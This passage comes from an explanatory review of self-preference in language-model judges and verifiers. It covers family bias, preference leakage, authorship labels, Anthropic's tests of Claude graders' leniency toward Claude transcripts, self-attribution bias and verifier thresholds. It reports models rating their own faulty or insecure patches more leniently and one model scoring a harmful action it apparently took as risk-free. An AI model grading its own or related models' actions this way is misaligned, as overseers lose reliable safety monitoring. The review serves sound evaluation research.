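All the judges in a row assessed the same answers, so the quality of those answers cannot explain the difference, which averaged 6.7 points. In a regression that also adjusted for estimated quality, length and similarity of style, the odds of a judge voting for an answer were 1.35 times as high when the judge and the model that wrote it belonged to the same family. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of a vote to 57 per cent.

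These figures probably understate the preference, because the judges named a different winner in 55 per cent of pairs when the order changed, and each such reversal counted as a tie. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average difference was 21.1 points, though that subset gives more weight to judges whose verdicts changed less often. Even 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a recent top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0.

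Awuni and colleagues then measured the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the others, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When they added this measure to the regression, the coefficient for sharing a family fell by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116. Sharing a family then multiplied the odds by only 1.12, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 53 per cent.

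Familiarity accounts statistically for 61 per cent of the family preference, but this does not show that it causes that share. Similar training could give two models the same writing habits and, separately, the same standards for judging answers, so familiarity could predict votes without influencing them. The remaining 39 per cent is equally hard to interpret, because 400 characters give only a rough measure of how familiar a long answer is. None of the preference in this experiment can come from judges recognizing their own answers, though a judge might have mistaken a related model's answer for its own.

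### Models trained on the judge's outputs

A model can also be related to a judge because it was trained on the judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models this way to test whether the judge would favour them. Developers often use the same strong model to write training data and to evaluate the model trained on it, so such a bias could raise a model's score for copying its evaluator.

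GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the base models Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They then compared two students of different teachers, with both teachers as judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had these win rates, in per cent:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
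|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8 | 63.2 |

Each judge preferred its own student. To calculate the preference leakage score, take the amount by which each teacher's rating of its own student exceeds the two judges' average rating of that student, divide it by that average, and then average the results for the two teachers. The result is 9.15 / 45.95, or 19.9 per cent, for GPT-4o and 9.15 / 54.05, or 16.9 per cent, for Gemini, so the score is 18.4 per cent. When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the judges' ratings, which is 18.3 percentage points here.

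The next table gives the average score on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests.

| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral-7B students (%) | Qwen2.5-14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The score shows only that two judges disagree, not which of them is biased. Human ratings of 100 requests suggested that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. This fits the near-zero scores in the last row, but those could also mean that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, which would cancel out in the score.

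Li and colleagues tested three kinds of relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: the two were the same model, one was derived from the other through training, or both belonged to the same family.

| Relationship | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Descendant of the judge, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Descendant of the judge, new prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
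| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

In the descendant rows, a student of the judge wrote the training data for a second student. This extra step barely weakened the judge's preference, even when the prompts were new. The judges in the last row were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Their low score may partly reflect less reliable judging, since random votes give a score of zero.

The score also depended on how the student learned from the teacher. It was 23.6 per cent when the student was trained on the teacher's answers, 5.2 per cent when it was trained on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7 per cent when the prompt included four of the teacher's answers. These results fit the familiarity account, because a student that imitates whole answers has the most opportunity to pick up the teacher's phrasing and layout.

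Li and colleagues also asked the judges to identify text by their students. Accuracy ranged from 41 to 53 per cent with single answers and from 30 to 52 per cent with pairs. A small classifier trained to distinguish the three teachers' students was right 82 per cent of the time, so the text carried clear traces of the teacher. The judges may have failed partly because they were asked whether a model trained on their outputs had written the text, and a judge might find the text familiar but still have no reason to answer yes.

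To find out which traces mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers, removing the original style, formatting or wording one at a time while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5 per cent to 9.0 without the style, 9.8 without the formatting and 11.2 without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8 per cent to between 14.5 and 18.2. It is unclear how much of the score would remain without all three.

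Evidence of an effect on real leaderboards is weak. Three Vicuna models, trained on the outputs of GPT models, ranked an average of 1.3 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on Arena, where people vote. Differences that small among about 40 models could easily be due to chance.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Related models share beliefs as well as phrasing. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured similarity from models' answers to multiple-choice questions, ignoring how they write. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce:

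observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models assign to each option, a₁ and a₂ are their average probabilities for the correct option, and k is the number of options. Suppose there are four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.6. Chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 / 3, or 0.413. If the observed agreement is 0.56, CAPA is 0.147 / 0.587, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would.

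Nine judges then marked written answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those by Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. This correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and was significant for all nine judges.

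This result could arise without any preference for familiar prose, because a judge that repeats its own factual errors when grading will also accept those errors from a similar model. Shared beliefs can't explain all self-preference, though. In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, three large judges still preferred their own responses to others with the same wrong answer.

Shared mistakes may become a bigger problem as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers.

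### Separating familiarity from authorship

Familiarity is a good candidate explanation when judges favour text they did not write, such as text from related models or student models. It could also explain why judges prefer their own answers even when they fail to recognise them. None of these studies establishes familiarity as the cause, because models that write alike also tend to share beliefs and standards of quality.

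Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity because self-preference disappeared in their blind test on selections. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance, so they reason that judges should have found their own selections familiar and favoured them. But every model chose from the same 200 prewritten sentences, so no selection contained the judge's own phrasing. The result is evidence against a preference for familiar content, but it provides little evidence about familiar wording.

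Other findings seem to require some representation of authorship. Chae and colleagues also changed judges' scores by labelling the same selection as the judge's own or as another model's. The text was identical under both labels, so familiar wording can't explain the difference. When gpt-oss-20B learned to claim Qwen's answers as its own, it began to rank them higher. Familiarity could explain that only if the training had also made gpt-oss-20B assign Qwen's answers a higher probability.

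The missing experiment, as Awuni and colleagues point out, is to change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality fixed. Code is well suited to this. An experimenter could rename variables, reorder independent lines and rewrite comments without changing which tests a program passes. With enough rewrites, both the judge's own programs and another model's would have versions with low and high perplexity. If an unfamiliar program by another model wrongly passed 20 per cent of its failed tests, the two explanations might predict these rates:

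| Program | If only familiarity matters (%) | If only authorship matters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Own, low perplexity | 30 | 30 |
| Own, high perplexity | 20 | 30 |
| Other model's, low perplexity | 30 | 20 |
| Other model's, high perplexity | 20 | 20 |

Ordinary comparisons mostly contrast the top row with the bottom row, where the explanations make the same predictions. Their predictions differ in the middle rows. If authorship had no effect there, heavy rewriting might have erased the traces the judge normally uses to identify the author. The experimenter would therefore need to repeat the test with the author stated, since the judge might still respond to authorship when told who wrote the program. Outside researchers could run these tests on open models, but not on GPT-5, the judge with the strongest self-preference on code, because they cannot measure its perplexity.

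## Changing the stated or implied author while the text stays the same

An experimenter can also leave the text alone and change only its apparent author. Suppose a judge gives a summary a 5 when the prompt presents it as the judge's own work, and a 4 when the prompt presents it as someone else's. The words are identical, so the extra point can't come from better writing, familiar phrasing or a shared factual error. The measure is

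label effect = score with the judge as stated author − score with another stated author

These experiments show how information about authorship affects a judge's evaluations, but not whether the effect is the same in blind evaluation, where the judge would have to identify the author from the text. A label can also affect evaluations for reasons other than favouritism. If the prompt names a well-known model as the author, the judge may rely on that model's reputation when the quality of the text is unclear.

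### Labels that name a model

Panickssery and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024. They showed models pairs of summaries labelled with their sources, either correctly or with the labels swapped, and asked which summary was better. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both reversed their preference when the labels were swapped, choosing the summary labelled as their own even though another source had written it. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

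Llama 2's result means little, because its choices depended mostly on the order of the summaries. Even without labels, GPT-4 very strongly preferred its own CNN/DailyMail summaries, which may have left the labels less room to change its choices. That wouldn't explain the result for GPT-3.5, which had no such preference on that dataset.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three then chose the best post for each title, with no author labels, correct labels or false labels. The table shows the percentage of the time each judge chose its own post. Random choice would give 33%.

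| Judge | No label | Correct label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0 | 44.7 | 25.8 (as "Gemini") |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3 | 11.3 | 51.4 (as "Claude") |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 18.5 (as "Gemini") |

Saraf and colleagues write that judges favoured posts they believed to be their own, but Gemini almost stopped choosing its own posts when they carried its name, and chose them about half the time when they carried Claude's. All three judges marked down posts that carried the name "Gemini".

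Even Claude's apparent self-preference may mostly reflect its reputation. Correct labels raised Claude's votes for its own posts by 13.3 percentage points, but they also raised ChatGPT's votes for Claude's posts by 11 points. That leaves about 2 points that could come from Claude favouring itself. With ten titles, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The labels shifted the models' votes by as much as 50 points, but shifted their ratings of the posts' coherence, informativeness and conciseness by no more than 12 on a scale of 100. A small change in how a judge rates two similar posts can reverse its vote, so large swings in votes don't necessarily mean that its assessment of the posts has changed much.

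### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

Chae and colleagues removed the effect of reputation by leaving out model names. Ten judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated sets of 20 story elements that the models had picked from a shared list. The prompt described each set as either "your own selection" or the selection of "another language model". Judges scored one set at a time from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether they made a story worth telling.

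The experimenters used each judge's earlier blind scores to form 40 pairs, each matching one of its own sets with a set by another model that it had scored about the same. Each model had made only 30 selections, so some sets appeared in more than one pair. The judge then rated both sets in every pair under both labels, three times each, which gave 4,800 ratings across the ten judges. These are the average scores:

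| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label added 0.43 points, whether it was true or false. Its effect was largest for how much the elements depended on one another (0.57) and for originality (0.53), and smallest for coherence (0.29). The selection's real author made almost no difference to the score, but the experimenters had chosen pairs that the judge scored alike, so this doesn't show that judges ignore real authorship.

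All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but not all for the same reason. The next table compares their labelled scores with their blind scores.

| Judge | Change when labelled "own" | Change when labelled "another" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
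| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

On average, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the "another" label lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the effect was a penalty for work labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 did not raise its scores for work labeled as its own. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, but they did not significantly lower scores for work labeled as another model's.

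A general dislike of machine-made work can't explain the gap, since both labels state or imply that a language model made the selection. The wording may explain some of it, because the prompt said that the judge had earlier picked these elements as the most useful for writing a story. A judge might reasonably expect such a selection to meet its own standards, and might raise its score if it was unsure.

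Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals by the same ten models, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10. It also raised the scores for novelty (by 0.24) and excitement (by 0.21) but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12, so it did more than make the scoring lenient. Perhaps a judge that rates an idea as more novel also rates it as harder to carry out.

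How well models recognize their own text already limits how much recognition could affect blind judging, and the size of the label effect limits it further. Suppose a judge that takes a text for its own reacts as it would to the label. Its average score for its own texts would then exceed its score for equally good texts by others by

expected advantage = label effect × (share of own texts claimed − share of other texts claimed)

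In the single-answer tests by St. Amand and colleagues, the difference in shares against equally rated rivals averaged 0.08. Multiplying this by a label effect of 0.43 gives an expected advantage of about 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. This estimate is rough because it combines different models and tasks.

### Anthropic's tests of its own graders

Anthropic uses Claude models to grade the behaviour of other Claude models in safety tests. If the grader is too lenient towards other Claude models, it could make a new model look safer than it is. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a label test for this bias.

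A small Claude model that was not one of the graders produced transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user. The prompt attributed the transcript to either Claude or another developer's model, and the grader then scored how safely the agent had behaved, from 0 to 10. Since the graders had written none of the transcripts, they had no text of their own to recognize.

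Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the transcript was attributed to a Claude model, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between, with noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was under 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

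The four versions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 differ in whether the prompt tells the grader that it is Claude and whether the grader can reason before scoring. Opus 4.8 had no measurable bias in any of them. Opus 4.7 had a small but statistically significant bias of at most 0.4 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from June reports the same test on Claude Mythos 5, but the later cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 have no section on it.

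A small average difference can hide a larger bias on the transcripts that contain unacceptable actions. If these make up 30 per cent of the transcripts and the grader adds one point only to them, its average score rises by just 0.3. The figures would be more informative if Anthropic reported the acceptable and unacceptable transcripts separately. The test also uses the name "Claude", so it can't distinguish a preference for the grader's own model family from an expectation that Claude models behave well.

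The test's main limitation is that every transcript came from the same small model, so a grader might pass and still favour text that it or a related model actually wrote. The test measures only how a stated author affects a grader's scores, and authorship can affect scores in other ways.

### Work in the judge's own turn

A conversation can also imply an author without naming one, because text in the assistant's turn is normally the model's own. Khullar and colleagues used this to test ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their judges rated actions, such as a proposed change to a program, in three formats:

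- Fresh context: the action appears in the user's message in a new conversation.
- Previous turn: the action appears in the assistant's turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

Khullar and colleagues found that models often rated an action as more correct or less risky in the second and third formats, and called this self-attribution bias. The bias appeared in all ten models, though not in every model on every task.

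The clearest evidence comes from code patches for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in software projects. Each project's own tests show whether a patch works. Judges rated the patches without running them, and Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing patch, with ties counted as half. If three working patches get ratings of 9, 8 and 6, and two failing patches get 7 and 3, the working patch has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ratings would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

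| Format | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

These figures appear to describe only GPT-5's ratings of its own patches, not an average over the ten models. An AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a judge that can't run the code. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38 per cent of its own failed solutions even in a fresh context. The SWE-bench patches may have been unusually easy to judge, so the drop in accuracy could be larger or smaller on other code.

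AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. If every rating had risen by the same amount, the order would not have changed. The upper limit of the scale could explain the difference, even if the model isn't defending its mistakes in particular, because a good patch already rated 9 can gain only one point, while a bad patch rated 3 can gain seven. Either way, a developer who merges every patch rated 7 or above will merge more faulty ones.

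Khullar and colleagues found similar shifts when the work was risky rather than just wrong. In one test, the judge was five times as likely to approve a patch with security flaws when the conversation presented the patch as the judge's own. In simulated office tasks, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a harmful action a risk score of 9 or 10 in a fresh context and 0 after apparently taking it. The opposite change was five to ten times less common. All these situations were artificial and short, so they don't show how often an agent would misjudge its own actions on a long, real task.

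When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason about risky code, the bias didn't change consistently, though it weakened with long reasoning in some other cases.

### Why the real author still matters

Placing a patch in the assistant's turn might raise its rating simply because it changes the prompt. For example, a fresh context may suggest that the user wants an independent review, which could make the judge stricter. If so, another model's patch should also get a higher rating when it appears in the assistant's turn. Khullar and colleagues tested this by having the models rate one another's work in both formats. On code, the bias was mostly limited to work that the judge had actually written. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches still had an AUROC of 0.99 when those patches appeared in Claude's own turn.

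Results for essays by other authors are also evidence against a general effect of the format. When the conversation presented such an essay as the judge's own, three of the ten models judged it less harmful and seven judged it more harmful. The average shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B. On some risky computer tasks, however, judges were more lenient when actions were presented as their own, even if they had not produced them, so the real author doesn't always matter.

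Neither shared mistakes nor a preference for familiar style is enough to explain the result on code, because a model's own patch has the same mistakes and style in a fresh context, where the model rated it accurately. The extra leniency appears only when the model's own text is in the assistant's turn. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the model somehow recognizes its answer. This recognition may be implicit, in which case direct questions about authorship wouldn't reveal it. Alternatively, another model's patch may look out of place in the assistant's turn, so the judge examines it more carefully.

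### The self-correction blind spot

A related experiment measures whether models correct a mistake when nobody asks them to check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models a wrong answer or a faulty solution. The mistake appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continued. The measure compares how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

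blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model recovers from 80 per cent of errors in the user's turn but only 28 per cent of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 65 per cent, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for the 14 models, none of which reasoned at length before answering, was 64.5 per cent. The problems ranged from simple arithmetic to competition mathematics, and tests on logic and object tracking gave a similar average. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

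The models clearly had the knowledge to fix many of these errors, but the result doesn't show that they favour their own work. A model is expected to reply to a wrong answer in a user's message, but it can stop after one in the assistant's turn because the response already looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design changes the text's author and its place in the conversation together, and so attributes the result to the text's conversational role rather than its authorship. The models also hadn't made these errors themselves, whereas Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias on code the models had written.

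Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Even this small share is hard to attribute to the change of role, because the sample contained only errors that a model had already missed once. The models might have caught some of them on a second look, whether they appeared in the user's turn or the model's own.

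Training explains much of the blind spot. Ordinary collections of example answers contain almost no correction words such as "wait" or "however", because people write and prefer polished answers. The written reasoning used to train reasoning models is full of them. The table shows the blind spot in per cent for models trained with and without such reasoning. A negative value means the model recovered more often when the error was in its own turn.

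| Model | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 97.1 | 88.9 |
| The same model after 5,306 examples of reasoning | 8.8 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8 | 68.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model based on it | 11.3 | −3.1 | −5.0 |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent without training. Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two small models that separates errors in the assistant's turn from the same errors in the user's turn. Pushing the activations towards the user's side made the models correct more errors. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work differently.

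The blind spot and self-attribution bias are probably different problems. Training on reasoning nearly removes the blind spot, because it teaches models to interrupt themselves and correct their errors. Self-attribution bias persists in reasoning models, even when the user explicitly asks for a rating.

### Stated and implied authors

Khullar and colleagues also told judges, in a fresh context, that they had written the insecure patch or that another model had, or named no author. They concluded that stated authorship has little effect. Most of the apparent disagreement with the label experiments disappears when each shift is expressed as a share of its scale's full range.

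| Experiment | Scale | Difference between stated authors | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, story elements | 1 to 7 | 0.43 | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | 1 to 10 | 0.20 | 2% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7, largest of four results | 0 to 10 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Khullar and colleagues, insecure patches | 0 to 10 | typically within 0.5 | up to 5% |

Khullar and colleagues call a difference of up to half a point small because the shifts they saw in the assistant's turn were much larger. Chae and colleagues had enough ratings to establish that a difference of about that size was real. Two of the experiments tested Claude Opus 4.7, and the results were roughly similar. The gap between the two labels was 5 per cent of the range with story elements and at most 4 per cent in Anthropic's test.

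The remaining differences could come from the task. A judge can point to a security flaw, but nobody can prove that a set of story elements is original, so a label can more easily influence judgments of originality. The effect was smaller for research proposals, even with the same judges and similar labels, which shows that its size varies with the material. The prompt's wording may matter too, since only the story prompt reminded judges that they had chosen the elements for their usefulness. The age of the models is a less likely explanation, because Khullar and colleagues tested older models than Chae and colleagues did, and in Anthropic's tests labels affected the newer Opus 4.8 less than Opus 4.7.

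A direct test would make the stated author conflict with the turn the text appears in. The experimenter could leave a model's own faulty patch in its own turn, then have the user say that another model's patch has replaced the original. If the rating fell to its level in a fresh context, the model's belief about who wrote the patch would be causing the leniency. If the rating stayed high, the cause would more likely be something the model can't set aside when told of a different author, such as the way it processes its own text in its own turn.

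## How self-preference distorts measured self-verification

In self-verification, a model sees a question and its own answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. A system can then show users only the answers the model accepts, or have the model try again after it rejects one. Researchers call the model that writes the answer the solver and the model that checks it the verifier, so in self-verification one model is both.

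A verifier that favours its own answers accepts too many of them. This can make it look more accurate than it is when most of the answers are right, and can hide a real ability to spot mistakes when most are wrong.

### Scoring a verifier

Two rates describe a verifier's behaviour:

true positive rate (TPR) = correct answers accepted / all correct answers

false positive rate (FPR) = incorrect answers accepted / all incorrect answers

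As in the self-recognition tests, balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, while raw accuracy also depends on the solver's accuracy, a:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

raw accuracy = a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − FPR)

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced verifier gain to measure what a check adds. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct, known as precision, minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier:

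precision = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR)

verifier gain = precision − a

A developer who shows users only accepted answers improves the accuracy of the answers they see by exactly the verifier's gain. Lu and colleagues also use gain to predict what happens when the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested this on 144 solver-verifier pairs, and the prediction was more accurate with up to ten attempts per question than with three.

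The prediction can fail if the solver makes the same mistakes every time. Suppose a solver always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.77 and an FPR of 0.23. Of the accepted answers, 77 per cent are right, so the gain is 27 points. But trying again never corrects the wrong answers, so the final accuracy remains 50 per cent.

### Equal skill with different thresholds

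Signal detection theory separates a verifier's skill from its leniency. It assumes that the verifier has some amount of evidence that an answer is right and accepts the answer if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Right answers produce more evidence on average than wrong ones. The distance between the two averages, in units of their spread, is the sensitivity d′. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which in the terms used here are

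d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −(z(TPR) + z(FPR)) / 2

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A negative c means that the verifier is lenient.

Consider two verifiers that both have a d′ of 1.5, so they separate right from wrong equally well. The neutral verifier has its threshold at the midpoint, which gives a TPR of 0.77 and an FPR of 0.23. The lenient one has a c of −0.75, which gives a TPR of 0.93 and an FPR of 0.50. The table also includes a verifier that accepts everything.

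| Solver's accuracy (%) | Verifier | Raw accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Neutral | 77 | 93 | 13 |
| 80 | Lenient | 85 | 88 | 8 |
| 80 | Accepts everything | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 30 | Neutral | 77 | 59 | 29 |
| 30 | Lenient | 63 | 44 | 14 |
| 30 | Accepts everything | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Suppose the neutral and lenient verifiers are the same model, judging other models' answers neutrally and its own leniently. On the easy questions, it would seem better at checking its own work, with a raw accuracy of 85 per cent, compared with 77 per cent on equally accurate work by others. On the hard questions, it would seem worse at checking its own work, with 63 per cent compared with 77. Its skill is the same throughout, and leniency lowers the gain in both cases. With these two thresholds, leniency raises raw accuracy whenever the solver is right more than about 63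 per cent of the time.

On the easy questions, even the verifier that accepts everything has higher raw accuracy than the neutral one. *SVSR* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, warns that when most answers are right, a verifier can score well by calling them all correct.

A strong solver might be lenient towards its own answers simply because they are usually right, rather than from favouritism. If 80 per cent of its answers are right, the threshold that maximizes raw accuracy is −0.92, which is even lower than the lenient verifier's. If the solver keeps that threshold on questions where only 30 per cent of its answers are right, it will accept far too many mistakes, because the best threshold there is +0.56.

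Gain has weaknesses too. A strict verifier with the same d′ and a c of +0.75 has a gain of 17 points on the easy questions, more than the neutral verifier, but it rejects half of the correct answers. Gain also depends on the solver's accuracy. The neutral verifier adds 13 points when the solver is right 80 per cent of the time but only 3.5 when it is right 95 per cent of the time, because there are fewer errors to remove. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the solver's accuracy, but leniency still lowers it here, from 77 to 72 per cent. If an experimenter reports both rates, readers can calculate all of these measures.

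Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, used d′ and c to study how three open models check worked solutions to mathematics problems. When a model had already checked and repaired a solution to a different problem in the same conversation, its rate of wrongly flagging correct solutions was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated conversation of the same length.

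The threshold became more lenient in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, and 13 of those shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ remained significant, though the test for d′ was half as sensitive. The earlier conversation was about another problem, so a preference for the text under review can't explain the shift. Leniency was useful here, as balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations. Ministral-3-14B, for instance, had wrongly flagged 69 per cent of correct solutions.

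### Checking oneself, relatives and other families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, logic puzzles, Sudoku and matrix multiplication. Their main comparisons used the 21 models that had further training after the base stage. Each verifier read a question and an answer, reasoned in writing, and then judged the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt described every answer as a student's, even when the verifier had written it.

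The researchers averaged each verifier's results separately for its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. Self-verification produced the smallest gains. More accurate solvers had higher false positive rates on their own answers and those of other models in their family, but slightly lower rates on answers from other families. Their raw accuracy as verifiers still rose, so they appeared better at checking their own work even though they accepted a larger share of their own errors.

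In these comparisons, solvers can differ in accuracy as well as in their relationship to the verifier. Suppose an unbiased verifier accepts 77 per cent of correct answers and 23 per cent of incorrect ones, whichever model wrote them. If 90 per cent of its own answers and 50 per cent of other families' answers are correct, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by 7 points for its own and 27 points for the others. A strong model that gains less from verifying its own answers may therefore have no self-preference.

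The higher false positive rates need a different explanation, but the solver could also be the cause. *Variation in Verification* showed that strong models' errors are harder to catch, and a strong model encounters such errors both when it checks its own answers and when it checks those of other strong models in its family.

Better evidence of bias comes from comparing different pairs of models. Lu and colleagues measured how similar the solutions of 12 models from four families were, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Gain fell with similarity across families, but within families the gains were too small to show a strong trend. Unlike CAPA, this measure doesn't correct for agreement between accurate models, so it may partly reflect the solver's strength.

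A second measure reduces that problem. The researchers calculated the probability each verifier assigned to each solver's text, then subtracted the solver's average across all verifiers. Verifiers again falsely accepted answers more often when the text was unusually familiar to them, with a slope of 0.459 across families and 0.238 within them. For gain, the slope was −0.183 across families but +0.043 within them, so the evidence that similarity reduces the benefit of a check applies only across families. The adjustment doesn't remove differences in the verifiers' overall leniency.

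### When a model has already checked its answer

Reasoning training made the pattern stronger. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after this training, which improved both families as solvers. Afterwards, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own answers, but more from checking those of other families. Some of the fall in gain is expected when a solver improves. If a solver's accuracy rises from 40 to 75 per cent and the neutral verifier doesn't change, the gain from verification falls from 29 to 16 points.

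The researchers also offer an explanation that doesn't involve favouritism, which is that reasoning models already check their work while solving problems. They searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96 per cent of outputs from Qwen3 and 73 per cent from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

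A simple example shows how this could raise the false positive rate. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. When asked to check its answers, it accepts all the right ones and catches 20 of its 30 errors. Its false positive rate is 33 per cent, and its gain is 17.5 points. Reasoning training then teaches it to catch and fix those 20 errors before it answers. It now gets 90 questions right and can't detect its 10 remaining errors. A separate check accepts all 10, so its false positive rate rises to 100 per cent and its gain falls to zero, even though the model is no more lenient than before.

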